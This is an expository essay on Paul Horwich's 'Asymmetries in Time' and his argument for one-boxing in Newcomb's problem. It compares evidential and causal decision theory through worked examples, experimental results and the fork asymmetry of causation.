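# Paul Horwich's "Asymmetries in Time" (1987) and its case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem

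## What is Newcomb's problem, and why is it in a book about time?

Paul Horwich (born 1947) is a British philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1973 to 1994 and moved to New York University in 2005. He studied physics at Oxford, wrote a doctoral thesis on the metric and topology of time, and later developed a minimalist theory of truth.

In *Asymmetries in Time* (1987), Horwich studies why the past and the future seem so different. People can influence the future but not the past, and they know much more about the past. Things commonly decay but seldom become ordered unaided. People usually explain an event by what came before it, hardly ever by what came after. Fundamental physics does not obviously explain these differences, since it seems to allow any process to run in either direction, as Price and Weslake note in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*. Horwich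 gives a unified account that also covers entropy, time travel, laws of nature and counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if things had gone otherwise). For instance, he traces people's special knowledge of the past to the fork asymmetry, the observed pattern that correlated events usually share an earlier cause but need not share a later effect.

In Chapter 11, Horwich turns to rational choice and defends an unpopular answer to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. He had already argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985) that people need not act only for the sake of what they might bring about, because it is enough that an act is highly correlated with something desirable.

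### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend at Princeton, and Nozick's 1969 article on it set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania".

A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a reliable predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects her to decide by flipping a coin. She knows all of this, and nothing she does now will change what the box contains.

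| | Box full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Box empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. This is an argument from dominance, the principle that one act is better than another if it does better in every possible state of the world, provided the act does not influence which state holds.

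The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why the proviso about influence matters with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. The reasoning fails because studying affects whether he passes. The same style of reasoning doesn't have this flaw in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has already acted.

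### Two ways to calculate

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that gives the best expected outcome when one conditions on having performed it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set the theory out in 1965. For an act A and possible states of the world S, the value of A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

where P(S | A) is the probability of the state given that one does A, and u is how good the result would be. V measures news value: how good it would be to learn that one has done the act.

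Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. A person who one-boxes can then be 99% confident that the box is full, and a person who two-boxes can be 99% confident that it is empty.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still favour it with a far less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is r, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × r and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r, so one-boxing is worth more once r exceeds 0.5005. Jeffrey, in a later chapter titled *Decision*, called the predictor's high accuracy a red herring for this reason. EDT favours one-boxing whenever the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because $1,000 is a thousandth of the prize.

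Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. In a simple version, K ranges over the possible states that lie outside the agent's influence, and the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

U measures efficacy, which is how much good the act would bring about. The only change from EDT is that the probabilities no longer depend on the act. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full.

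- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, put the two formulas in a common framework and noted that the EDT value of an act equals the CDT value it would have if the agent first updated her beliefs on the news that she was doing it. Suppose an agent is sure that she will two-box, and trusts a 99% accurate predictor. She thinks the opaque box is 1% likely to be full. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith calculates that, at this probability, CDT values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000. EDT also values two-boxing at $11,000, but it values one-boxing at $990,000, because it uses the beliefs she would have if she learned that she was one-boxing. The two theories therefore agree on the value of two-boxing but differ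 by $980,000 on the value of one-boxing.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have an obvious reply to the dominance argument. If many people face the predictor, most of those who take one box leave with $1,000,000, and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, used the one-boxers' taunt as the title of a short paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981).

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, considers two ways to turn the taunt into an argument. The first appeals to expected returns. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected return of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so if we should maximise expected return, we should one-box. But expected return in this sense is EDT's V, and defenders of CDT deny that we should maximise V. Wells thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in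 Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than people who follow CDT, and one-boxers say the best explanation is that EDT gives them rational advice.

Causalists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Lewis quotes the moral Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew in 1978, that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, the box that might have held it was empty, and leaving the $1,000 would only have made them poorer.

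Wells supports the reply with a variant in which the million goes to people an observer judged to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who takes one box every month grows rich, and a green-eyed person who takes both does not. Nobody would infer that taking one box was wise, because the blue-eyed person had better opportunities and wasted $1,000 each time. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan, one-boxers are likewise rich because they tend to have the neural property that the predictor rewards.

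The analogy will do little to persuade a committed one-boxer. People know their own eye colour, so their choice of boxes gives them no further evidence about the money. Wells accepts that EDT therefore favours two-boxing in the eye-colour case. In the original problem, the agent does not know what the scan showed, and her choice is the best evidence she has. Calling the million an opportunity that she either had or lacked all along assumes the causalist's way of dividing up the situation, which a one-boxer need not accept.

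Lewis conceded as much. He tried to show that both sides must accept that a predictor could reward irrationality, using a mirror image of Newcomb's problem. In it, the predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard, whichever choice that is. The story contradicts itself. Once the agent believes the announcement, the choice that earns the million has the higher expected value given that she makes it, so EDT counts it as rational. An evidentialist can therefore never expect, when choosing, that the irrational option will earn more. This lets one-boxers consistently deny that a predictor could reward irrationality, though two-boxers can still consistently believe it. "So it's a standoff", Lewis wrote. *Richness and rationality*, a later paper on the argument, defends this assessment and lists Terence Horgan, a prominent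 one-boxer, alongside Lewis among those who thought that the argument settles nothing.

Causalists can also grant that a person who expects to meet such a predictor has reason to become a one-boxer beforehand, since the disposition would lead the predictor to fill the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a partial reconciliation. The original dispute remains, because causalists still hold that the act of one-boxing forgoes $1,000.

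If the riches argument ends in deadlock, a one-boxer needs other grounds to persuade anyone. The abstract of Horwich's article lists four objections to CDT, and none of them is that one-boxers end up richer. The objections concern the theory's complexity, its commitment to situations in which every possible act would be irrational, an arbitrary time bias, and a split between what one ought to do and what one ought to hope for.

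### Where Horwich stood

By the time Horwich wrote, CDT had several versions. Robert Stalnaker had sketched one in a 1972 letter to Lewis, using the probabilities of statements about what would happen if one acted. Gibbard and Harper developed that idea in print and distinguished an act's news value from its efficacy. Skyrms and Lewis produced versions that divide the possibilities according to what the agent can and cannot influence. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis granted that the noncausal theory was simpler but held that it gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem and similar cases.

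More surprisingly, several philosophers who wanted to keep EDT also wanted to take both boxes. Ellery Eells argued in a 1982 book that EDT could be reconciled with two-boxing. Jeffrey devised EDT but, unlike Horwich, did not defend one-boxing. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of Eells's book, Jeffrey thought that CDT gave the right answer.

A medical case shows why an evidentialist might hesitate to follow the formula. Jeffrey took it from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that smoking might not cause lung cancer and that a gene might incline people to both. The gene would then be a common cause, an event or condition that produces two others and so makes them correlated although neither causes the other. Jeffrey supposed that carriers of the bad variant have a 20% chance of cancer and everyone else a 1% chance, whether they smoke or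 not. He also supposed that 90% of carriers continue smoking, against 50% of the rest, and that a smoker gives herself a 30% chance of being a carrier. Her probability of cancer is then about 9.3% given that she continues and 2.5% given that she quits. On these figures EDT initially ranks quitting above continuing, even though on Fisher's hypothesis quitting would only be good news about her genes and would do nothing for her health.

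In 1983 Jeffrey proposed that a rational act must be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best supposing one has decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing passes this test but one-boxing fails, because someone who has decided to take one box and is confident that it is full would do better still by taking both. Jeffrey acknowledged that the criterion failed in other cases. In *Decision* he came to doubt that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all, since Fisher's smoker is "not so much trying to make [her] mind up" as finding out what her genes have already determined.

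Horwich took a more direct line than Eells or Jeffrey. He kept EDT and accepted the one-boxing that its formula appears to imply. Horgan had also defended one-boxing, in 1981. Nozick favoured one box if the predictor is infallible and both boxes otherwise, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Horwich thanked Gibbard, Eells, Jeffrey, Lewis and Skyrms for comments on a draft, so his opponents knew his argument before it appeared. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that the same article cites, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

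### Choosing with the past in view

Changing when the box is filled helps show why this dispute belongs in a book about time. Suppose that, instead of anyone making a prediction, an attendant watches the agent choose and puts the million in the opaque box the next day if she took only that box. The attendant makes mistakes 1% of the time. The probabilities of a full box given each choice are the same as before, so EDT still values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. CDT now gives the same figures, because the agent's choice influences what the attendant does. The two theories disagree only when the box is filled before the choice and the choice has no influence on its contents.

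CDT thus relies, in practice, on the asymmetry at the centre of Horwich's book, which is that people can influence later events but not earlier ones. Price and Weslake show how hard it is to say why that asymmetry should govern deliberation. They imagine someone with a ticket for a lottery that was drawn yesterday, who has not heard the result. It seems absurd for her to do anything now to make it more likely that her ticket won. If causes precede their effects merely by definition, as David Hume proposed, then the fact that her present act cannot cause yesterday's result does not explain why this is absurd. And if some present act did guarantee that she had won, they ask why she should care whether it was called a "cause". They conclude that an account of the direction of causation ought to explain why people act for future ends and not for past ones, or at least that the two should be explained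 together.

No account has yet fully met that demand. Fernandes (2023) reviews three programmes for explaining why causes come before their effects, including one that builds on the fork asymmetry, and judges none of them complete. On a natural reconstruction of Horwich's plan, the book has a chapter on choice because anyone who explains the direction of causation by a pattern in the world's correlations has to say whether that pattern gives an agent any reason to ignore what her act indicates about the past.

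## Why does Horwich reject causal decision theory?

Horwich argues that we cannot choose between EDT and CDT by checking their advice about everyday choices against common sense, because the two theories agree in normal circumstances.

The agreement is usually easy to see. Studying makes a student more likely to pass and is also good evidence that she will. The agreement is harder to see if, as Fisher suggested, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, because smoking is then a symptom of something the smoker cannot change. Almost everyone thinks that a smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis has no medical reason to quit. If EDT advised her to quit, causalists would have a fairly ordinary counterexample to it.

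### The smoker who notices her craving

Evidentialists usually answer with the tickle defence. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and a smoker can tell whether she has one. Once she knows that, the craving screens off her choice from the gene, meaning that her decision to smoke gives her no further evidence about her genes.

Suppose we add a craving to Jeffrey's example. The pleasure of smoking is worth 1 unit and cancer is worth −100. The craving affects 90% of carriers and 40% of other people. Whatever their genes, 98% of people with the craving continue to smoke, as do 18% of people without it. These numbers keep the smoking rates that Jeffrey assumed.

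| What the smoker knows | Cancer risk if she continues | Cancer risk if she quits | EDT value of continuing | EDT value of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her craving | 9.3% | 2.5% | −8.3 | −2.5 |
| She has the craving | 10.3% | 10.3% | −9.3 | −10.3 |
| She does not have the craving | 2.3% | 2.3% | −1.3 | −2.3 |

Noticing the craving is bad news, but it is equally bad whatever she does next. EDT and CDT then both rank continuing 1 unit above quitting.

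The result depends on carriers and non-carriers with the same craving being equally likely to quit. Suppose instead that, among people with the craving, 1% of carriers and 3% of non-carriers quit. A smoker with the craving then has a 10.4% risk of cancer if she continues and 5.6% if she quits, so according to EDT she should quit. The defence therefore fails if the smoker has statistics about people exactly like herself, with the same cravings and reasoning, and the correlation persists among them.

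It can also fail if she does not know her own motives. Wolfgang Schwarz describes such a case in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Arif Ahmed's 2014 defence of EDT. In Schwarz's version, the gene produces a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent has only a mild taste for smoking and is not a carrier, but she does not know either fact. EDT advises her to refrain because refraining would be strong evidence that she lacks the gene, while CDT advises her to smoke.

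Ahmed cites Horwich for the idea that people who lack full information about their own beliefs and desires could not apply a decision rule at all. Schwarz rejects this because a rule such as EDT requires someone to choose the act that is best by the beliefs and desires she actually has, and she could do that without being able to report them. He seems right. Horwich's claim about ordinary cases is still plausible for people who know roughly why they want a cigarette, but it does not cover everyone.

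### Why self-knowledge might not help against the predictor

Eells thought that self-knowledge would rescue EDT from the smoking case and also change its advice in Newcomb's problem. He assumed that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that, on this assumption, a person who knows her beliefs and desires already has any evidence her choice could give her about the common cause. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT advises her to take both boxes.

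Horwich therefore needs self-knowledge to be enough in the smoking case but not in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues against Eells that an agent may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. She may doubt, for instance, that she chooses by maximising expected utility. Her choice could then still be evidence about the prediction.

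On a natural reconstruction, this gives Horwich the difference he needs between the smoking case and Newcomb's problem. The gene affects how much someone wants to smoke, which she can notice. A good predictor may have studied how she turns her desires into decisions, which she may not be able to observe. But genes might not work only through cravings. If a gene affected how people weigh their reasons, Horwich's objection to Eells would apply to the smoker too, and EDT would advise her to quit.

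Eells responded to this kind of objection by treating deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps learning about herself. Skyrms modelled such a process and found that it can stop before the agent decides. In his model, the correlation between choice and prediction weakens as the agent becomes nearly certain of either choice. She may begin by leaning towards one box, but as she gets closer to deciding, her choice becomes weaker evidence about the million. At some point the two options look equally good to her, and she stays there, just short of resolving to one-box.

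Huttegger argues that she has no reason to stop thinking at that point, because she could still learn more about her own attitudes. In his model she keeps learning, the correlation keeps fading, and she ends up taking both boxes. He accepts that this can fail if she believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, which is close to the situation Horwich described. He adds that such an agent is in an odd position, because she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing her choice.

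Bas van Fraassen found another gap in Eells's argument, using two prisoners who think alike. Each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but each prisoner's choice is evidence of the other's. Self-knowledge might remove that evidence, but van Fraassen supposed that each prisoner may slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and that when one slips the other probably does too. A prisoner learns nothing about slips from knowing his own beliefs and desires, so his act is again evidence of what the other does, and EDT advises silence. Eells and Elliott Sober replied that standards of rational choice apply less as such slips become more likely. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that the standards still apply as long as deliberation makes some difference to what the prisoner does.

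Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, gives a more everyday example. A cinema-goer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal message only when there is popcorn, and that she will go to buy some only if the message influences her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT favours it. Under CDT, she should stay in her seat, because she is nearly sure that the trip would be wasted. Monitoring her own deliberation does not help, because as she becomes convinced that she will go, she also becomes convinced that there is popcorn. Sobel thinks that EDT is plainly wrong here. Horwich could reply that hidden messages are hardly normal circumstances, but the example shows how much his claim depends on being restricted to normal circumstances.

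### Is causal decision theory too complicated?

If everyday cases cannot decide between the theories, other considerations matter more. The first one Horwich lists is that CDT is more complex. EDT needs only the agent's probabilities and how much she values each outcome, while CDT also needs her beliefs about what her acts can influence. In his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that many people find the concept of causal influence ill-defined, and that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy.

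The simple formula for CDT needs a restriction on how the possibilities are divided, as Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose someone divides them into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 99% and 1%. One-boxing then comes out at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, the opposite of what CDT is supposed to advise. The division fails because the agent can influence whether the prediction is right, even though she cannot influence the prediction itself. Lewis avoided the problem by restricting the formula to possibilities that describe how outcomes depend on the agent's acts. EDT gives the same answer however one divides the possibilities. Sobel and James Joyce later devised versions of CDT that do so too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though their formulas are more elaborate.

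Causalists can reply that EDT gives wrong advice in Newcomb's problem, and that its simplicity doesn't make up for this. People also need beliefs about causes for many other purposes, so CDT doesn't require a new kind of belief. And simplicity doesn't necessarily favour one-boxing, since Eells also valued EDT's economy but thought that EDT supported taking both boxes. The complexity objection therefore matters only to someone who already regards the two theories' advice as equally defensible.

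### Death in Damascus

Horwich also objects that CDT implies that in some situations every possible act would be irrational. The abstract of his article contains no example, but the best-known candidate is *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper presented in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment had always been in Aleppo.

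Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death has an appointment book, written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, that lists a city for each person. The man dies if he is in the city listed for him and survives otherwise.

Suppose the predictions are 99% accurate for either city, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. If the man becomes sure that he will go to Aleppo, he should be 99% confident that the book lists Aleppo. CDT then values going to Aleppo at 0.01 and staying in Damascus at 0.99, so he should stay. But if he becomes sure that he will stay, the values reverse and he should go. CDT thus favours whichever city he has not settled on. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call the traditional solutions to such problems unstable for this reason.

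EDT assigns both options a value of 0.01. Under EDT, he may do either if the journey is free, but he should stay if he would have to pay for a camel. His decision does not undermine itself, because EDT evaluates each option on the assumption that he takes it. Jeffrey's requirement that an act be ratifiable has the same problem as CDT here, since neither city still looks best once the man has decided on it. The example thus gives evidentialists some reason to leave EDT unamended, as Horwich did.

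Some causalists reply that the man should not act until he has finished deliberating. As he leans towards Aleppo, he gets evidence that Aleppo is dangerous, which makes Damascus look better, and vice versa. If the predictions are equally accurate for each city, he ends up thinking he is 50% likely to go to either. CDT then values both options at 0.5, so neither is irrational. Joyce has defended the underlying principle that people should choose only after taking account of all the information their deliberation can give them.

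This answers Horwich's objection as stated, but the result is still strange. When the man reaches this balance, CDT values each option as if it gave him a 50% chance of survival, yet he believes his chance is only 1%. A causalist can explain that the 50% is the probability that the book names the other city, ignoring the evidence his choice will provide, while the 1% takes it into account. An evidentialist will ask why he should ignore that evidence.

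A blunter reply is that the man should do whatever CDT ranks highest given his present beliefs. Armendt defends this view using a different example, in which only one of three options would still look best after the agent had chosen it. He argues that a correct choice is one that maximises causal expected utility, and that it is merely "a pleasant state of affairs" if the agent would also remain happy with it. She should use anything she learns while deliberating, but an agent's failure to learn is not a defect in CDT. On this view, the man in Damascus always has a rational option. For example, if he starts out 60% confident that he will go to Aleppo, he should stay in Damascus.

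Armendt's reply removes the charge that every act is irrational, since that charge depends on the assumption that a rational act must still look best after one has chosen it. But the reply makes what the man should do depend on which way he happened to be leaning when he started deliberating. Two people with identical evidence about Death's book could rationally make opposite choices because they began with different hunches about what they would do.

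Someone who finds both replies unsatisfying can still reject one-boxing. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* rejects CDT's rule but still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In their counterexample to the rule, an agent chooses between box A, box B and an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor predicted that she would take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

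The two boxes contain $100 between them, so their values under CDT add up to $100, and at least one must be worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope. But someone who takes either box will almost certainly find it empty, and Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. They defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem with a different principle, which links rational choice to what can guide an agent and to which option would actually turn out best. So cases like this may give people a reason to abandon CDT without giving them a reason to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

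### Doing one thing and hoping for another

Horwich also objects that CDT implicitly separates what a person ought to do from what she ought to hope for. A committed causalist who has chosen in Newcomb's problem but cannot remember her choice should hope to learn that she took one box, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. Yet she believes that one-boxing would have been the wrong choice.

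EDT leaves no such gap, because it ranks acts by how much the agent would welcome the news that she had performed them. Jeffrey wrote in 1965 that preferring an act as news is effectively the same as preferring to perform it, since the agent "makes the news".

Joyce answers the objection in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Greene and colleagues quote in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. He argues that asking what news an act would bring is different from asking what it would cause. A causalist can wish she were the sort of person who refuses the extra $1,000 and still see no reason to refuse it. Joyce thinks this explains why people feel torn about Newcomb's problem, but he holds that "efficacy should always win out" when they decide how to act.

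This seems a good reply to the charge that CDT is confused. People often hope for things they can't control, such as having inherited healthy genes, so hope and choice already follow different rules. Horwich's complaint is more specific: the causalist hopes to learn that she herself freely made what she regards as a mistake. How serious a problem this is depends on how closely one thinks a theory of choice should match a theory of desire. Sobel, a causalist who took this connection seriously, argued in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991) that even ideal followers of the two theories would hope for different things in some cases where they have no choice to make. If he is right, a causalist might develop her own account of rational hope and narrow the gap Horwich points to without adopting EDT.

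Greene and colleagues tested whether people without philosophical training separate the two questions as Joyce does. They asked US participants to imagine a game show on which the host offers them $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong in 2 million predictions has already predicted their answer. If it predicted that they would refuse, $1 million is already in their bank account. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing and accepting to two-boxing. After choosing, participants imagined waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made.

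| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People left after exclusions | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxers | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Two-boxers | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |
| Two-boxers who preferred to learn that they had two-boxed | 9 of 15 | 56 of 61 |
| One-boxers who preferred to learn that they had one-boxed | 76 of 84 | 30 of 31 |

Greene and colleagues had expected two-boxers to prefer the news that they had one-boxed. Most did not, and in the second experiment only 5 of 61 did. The researchers conclude that lay two-boxers generally do not distinguish what they would choose from what they would like to learn.

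The experiments have some weaknesses. The researchers excluded more than two-thirds of the participants in each, mostly for failing attention checks or misunderstanding the stories, which left only 15 two-boxers in the first experiment. Some two-boxers may also have ignored the correlation between their choice and the $1 million. For them, learning that they had accepted the $1,000 would be good news, and their answers would fit Joyce's distinction. Even a clearer result would not refute Joyce, who was describing how people should reason. It would only undermine the suggestion that ordinary two-boxers take both boxes because they have grasped his distinction.

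The results do not help Horwich much either. Most participants wanted to learn that they had done what they chose to do, which fits his view that choices and such preferences should match, but in the second experiment most of them had chosen to two-box. The large shift between the experiments supports his suspicion that intuition cannot settle the matter. The second version explained that the machine had collected its information before the show and tested whether participants understood what would happen if the machine was wrong. The researchers suspect that the questions about wrong predictions caused most of the shift by making it clear that the money was either there or not, but they cannot be sure because the second experiment also used a different recruitment website.

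The same participants answered a question about future bias, the preference for having pleasures in the future and pains in the past, other things equal. Since causalists disregard what their choices reveal about the past, Greene and colleagues expected two-boxers to show more of this bias. They found no significant difference. In the first experiment, 40.0% of two-boxers and 35.7% of one-boxers were future-biased, and in the second, 37.7% and 41.9%. Two-boxers may therefore care about the past as much as one-boxers do and still think it irrelevant to what they should do now, which is the attitude Horwich attacks when he accuses CDT of an arbitrary time bias.

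## What does the direction of causation have to do with one-boxing?

Under CDT, people should ignore what their acts indicate about the past, so whether its time bias is arbitrary depends partly on what distinguishes causes from effects. Horwich's account of that distinction starts from a pattern of correlations that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in *The Direction of Time* (1956).

### Forks that open towards the future

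Sober and Barrett (1992), in *Conjunctive Forks and Temporally Asymmetric Inference*, explain the pattern with Reichenbach's example of two actors in the same company. Each actor is ill about one day in 100. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill about one day in 10,000, but they nearly always fall ill together. The likely explanation is that they share their meals and the food is sometimes bad. Once we know whether the food was bad on a given day, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change how likely the other is to be ill.

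For example, suppose a common cause C has a probability of 0.5. Two later events, A and B, each have a probability of 0.8 if C occurs and 0.2 if it does not.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of both | Probability of both if A and B were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C occurs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C does not occur | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| We do not know whether C occurs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

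A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, but C screens off A from B, meaning that the correlation disappears once we know about C.

Common effects usually behave differently. Suppose a machine can develop two independent faults, each with a probability of 0.5, and stops if either occurs. Once we know that it has stopped, each fault has a probability of 2/3. If the faults were still independent, the probability of both would be 4/9, but it is only 1/3. Learning that the machine has stopped has therefore made the two faults correlated.

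The arithmetic does not involve time. The fork asymmetry is the claim that, in the actual world, when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, an earlier event usually screens them off and a later one rarely does. Horwich explains this by "initial micro-chaos", the hypothesis that the early universe contained no correlations among its microscopic details. Later correlations must then have arisen from something that happened since. No similar condition holds at the end of the universe, so correlated events need not have a common effect.

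Sober and Barrett find this explanation unclear and offer a different reason for the asymmetry. A common effect can screen off its causes from each other only if the strength and frequency of the causes happen to match exactly, so almost any change would stop it from doing so. Bad food, a common cause, would still screen off the actors' illnesses from each other even if it became rarer.

### Knowledge of the past

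The same numbers show how Horwich can attribute people's special knowledge of the past to forks. Observing A raises the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.8, and observing B as well raises it to 0.94. Five such traces would raise it to 0.999. Yet someone who knew only that C had occurred would give each trace a probability of 0.8, and all five together just 0.33. Traces can therefore make a past event nearly certain even though none of them was nearly certain beforehand. *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis* defends a later version of the idea, using the fork asymmetry to explain why we have records only of the past.

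Steven Savitt argued in 1990 that Horwich's account improves on Reichenbach's but fails to show that our special knowledge of the past derives from the fork asymmetry. He also wrote a critical notice of the book, *Paul Horwich Asymmetries in Time* (1991).

Sober and Barrett raise a difficulty for any such account, which is that learning a lot about something is different from knowing a lot about it. Observing A raises the probability of C to 0.8 but that of B only to 0.68, so we learn more from a trace about its cause than about the cause's other effects. But we may already have known much more about one of those effects. An astronomer can be surer of next year's eclipses than of last century's weather, whatever traces the weather left. Forks guarantee that we end up knowing more about the cause only if we knew at least as much about it as about the other effect to begin with.

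They also object that Horwich assumes part of what he needs to show. If we know that the actors eat together, we can infer from their illnesses that the food was bad, but his argument does not establish that they eat together. And some correlations have no common cause. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen over the past two centuries, for unrelated reasons.

### The predictor's fork

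Horwich's account of causal direction belongs to the same tradition. Price and Weslake place it among theories that look for a "third arrow", a physical asymmetry that connects the direction of causation with the direction of time. *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities* also lists Horwich among philosophers who have used the fork asymmetry for this purpose. Roughly, on such a theory, a cause sits where a fork divides and its effects at the tips, and causes come before their effects because forks nearly always open towards the future.

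In Newcomb's problem, an earlier state of the agent, such as her character or brain state, leads to both the prediction and her choice. Let C be a disposition to one-box, A the act of one-boxing and B a full opaque box. With the probabilities in the table, the predictor is right only 68% of the time, but EDT still values one-boxing at $680,000 and two-boxing at $321,000.

The result changes if the agent knows whether she has the disposition. If she knows that she has it, the box is 80% likely to be full whatever she chooses, and the expected values under EDT are $800,000 for one-boxing and $801,000 for two-boxing. If she knows that she lacks it, the figures are $200,000 and $201,000. The case for one-boxing thus depends on her not knowing what the predictor saw.

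CDT recommends two-boxing even if she doesn't know whether she has the disposition. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, CDT averages them and values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. It does not count her choice as evidence about which case she is in.

A fork theory of causation supports the causalist's description of the problem. Given the earlier state, the choice and the contents of the box are no longer correlated, so the choice does not cause the contents. Horwich can accept this and still deny that it determines what the agent should do.

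### Is the time bias arbitrary?

Horwich objects that CDT weighs an act's correlations with future events differently from its correlations with past events. It therefore recommends one-boxing if an attendant fills the box after the choice, but not if a predictor fills it beforehand.

In the abstract of his 1985 article, Horwich calls this bias "arbitrary" without mentioning forks or any other theory of causation, so the charge does not depend on the book's account. The account can still be used to strengthen the charge, though the following argument is a reconstruction: if the direction of causation is only a pattern in how correlations are arranged, causalists need to explain why that pattern should decide which correlations matter to a choice. Horwich seems to have had a similar worry about counterfactuals. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes cites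 his book for a concern related to her own, that adjusting a theory of counterfactuals until it matches our intuitions does not explain why counterfactuals matter to decisions.

Price and Weslake ask two-boxers why it should matter whether an act counts as a cause, the same question they asked about yesterday's lottery. They think that adding a causal arrow over and above physics would not help, because the arrow could then have been reversed without any difference in the physics, and nobody would be able to tell.

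Causalists can reply that their theory does not favour the future as such. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow calculates the value of an act from the agent's beliefs, her desires and what the act would bring about, using a formula that makes no reference to time.

One of Gallow's examples shows that CDT also gives no weight to some evidence about the future. On Christmas Eve, you and your sister each have a wrapped gift, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. A reliable oracle who has seen the future tells you that the toy is in whichever gift you will put a sticker on. Putting the sticker on your own gift would be excellent evidence that you will open a toy tomorrow, but CDT gives you no reason to prefer either gift, because the sticker does not affect what is in them. The same is true in the smoking-gene case, where the cancer would lie in the future but CDT gives no weight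 to the evidence that smoking provides about it.

CDT would also take account of the past if people could influence it. Suppose the predictor used a time machine to watch the agent choose, then went back and filled the box accordingly. Her choice would cause the box to be full or empty, and CDT would recommend one-boxing. Fernandes argues in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation* that such stories are coherent, and notes that some solutions to Einstein's equations allow an object to return to its own past. Price and Weslake add that a one-boxer might claim that ordinary Newcomb problems involve backward causation.

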